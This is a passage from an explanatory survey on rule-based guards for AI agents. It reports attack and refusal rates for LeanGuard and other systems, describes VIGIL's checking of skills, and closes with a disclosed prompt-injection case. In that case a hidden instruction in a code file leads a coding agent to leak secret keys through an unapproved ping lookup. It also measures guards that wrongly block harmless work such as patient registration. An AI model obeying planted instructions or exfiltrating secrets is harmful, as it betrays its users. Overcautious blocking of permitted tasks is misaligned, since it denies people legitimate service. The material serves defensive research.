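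LeanGuard has a similar drawback when its permissions are too narrow. In one set of tests, the agent was allowed to read records but not change them. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. About half of the harmless tasks that no longer succeeded were medical ones in which the guard blocked the agent from registering the patient. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, success stayed at 75%.

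How much work is lost depends largely on what the agent can do after a refusal. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to suspicious tool calls. Ending the task stopped every attack, but no task succeeded. Only warning the agent let 11.9% of attacks through. Blocking the call with an explanation stopped the attacks and preserved the most work.

Explanations also helped in LeanGuard, where the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1% when the refusal named the rule and gave a hint. Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for permitted alternatives to 252 calls that it had refused because of the values in them. For 88 of these calls, Lean found an alternative and proved that it was permitted, typically in about two milliseconds. Most of the alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that the new call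 is permitted, but the customer may still want something else.

Trying to reduce refusals can weaken the rules. The IBM-linked system drops any question that would flag more than 10% of a tool's calls during development. This removes badly worded questions, but it could also remove a good one if agents often break the rule it checks. A person should look at the flagged calls before the system drops the question.

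### From simulations to real products

These measurements come from simulations in which language models play the customers, and a wrongly refused customer can't complain to a manager or take their business elsewhere. The figures show that compiled rules can block forbidden calls, but not how often such rules would fail in a company's daily use.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real conditions by using *skills*, which are packages of instructions and tools that companies publish for agents. It compiles a skill's written requirements into rules about the whole sequence of tool calls, such as requiring an agent to validate a file before another tool uses it. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

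The researchers confirmed violations in 34 of 216 test runs of real skills from vendors including NVIDIA and Databricks. They also found a defect in NVIDIA's specifications, which the company acknowledged. VIGIL can't check what happens inside a script that the agent runs, so it would miss any violation there.

Permissive errors occur in products people use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes one in the coding agent Claude Code. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran `ping`, which tests a network connection, without approval. A malicious instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the address that `ping` looked up, and the lookup would deliver the keys to the attacker.
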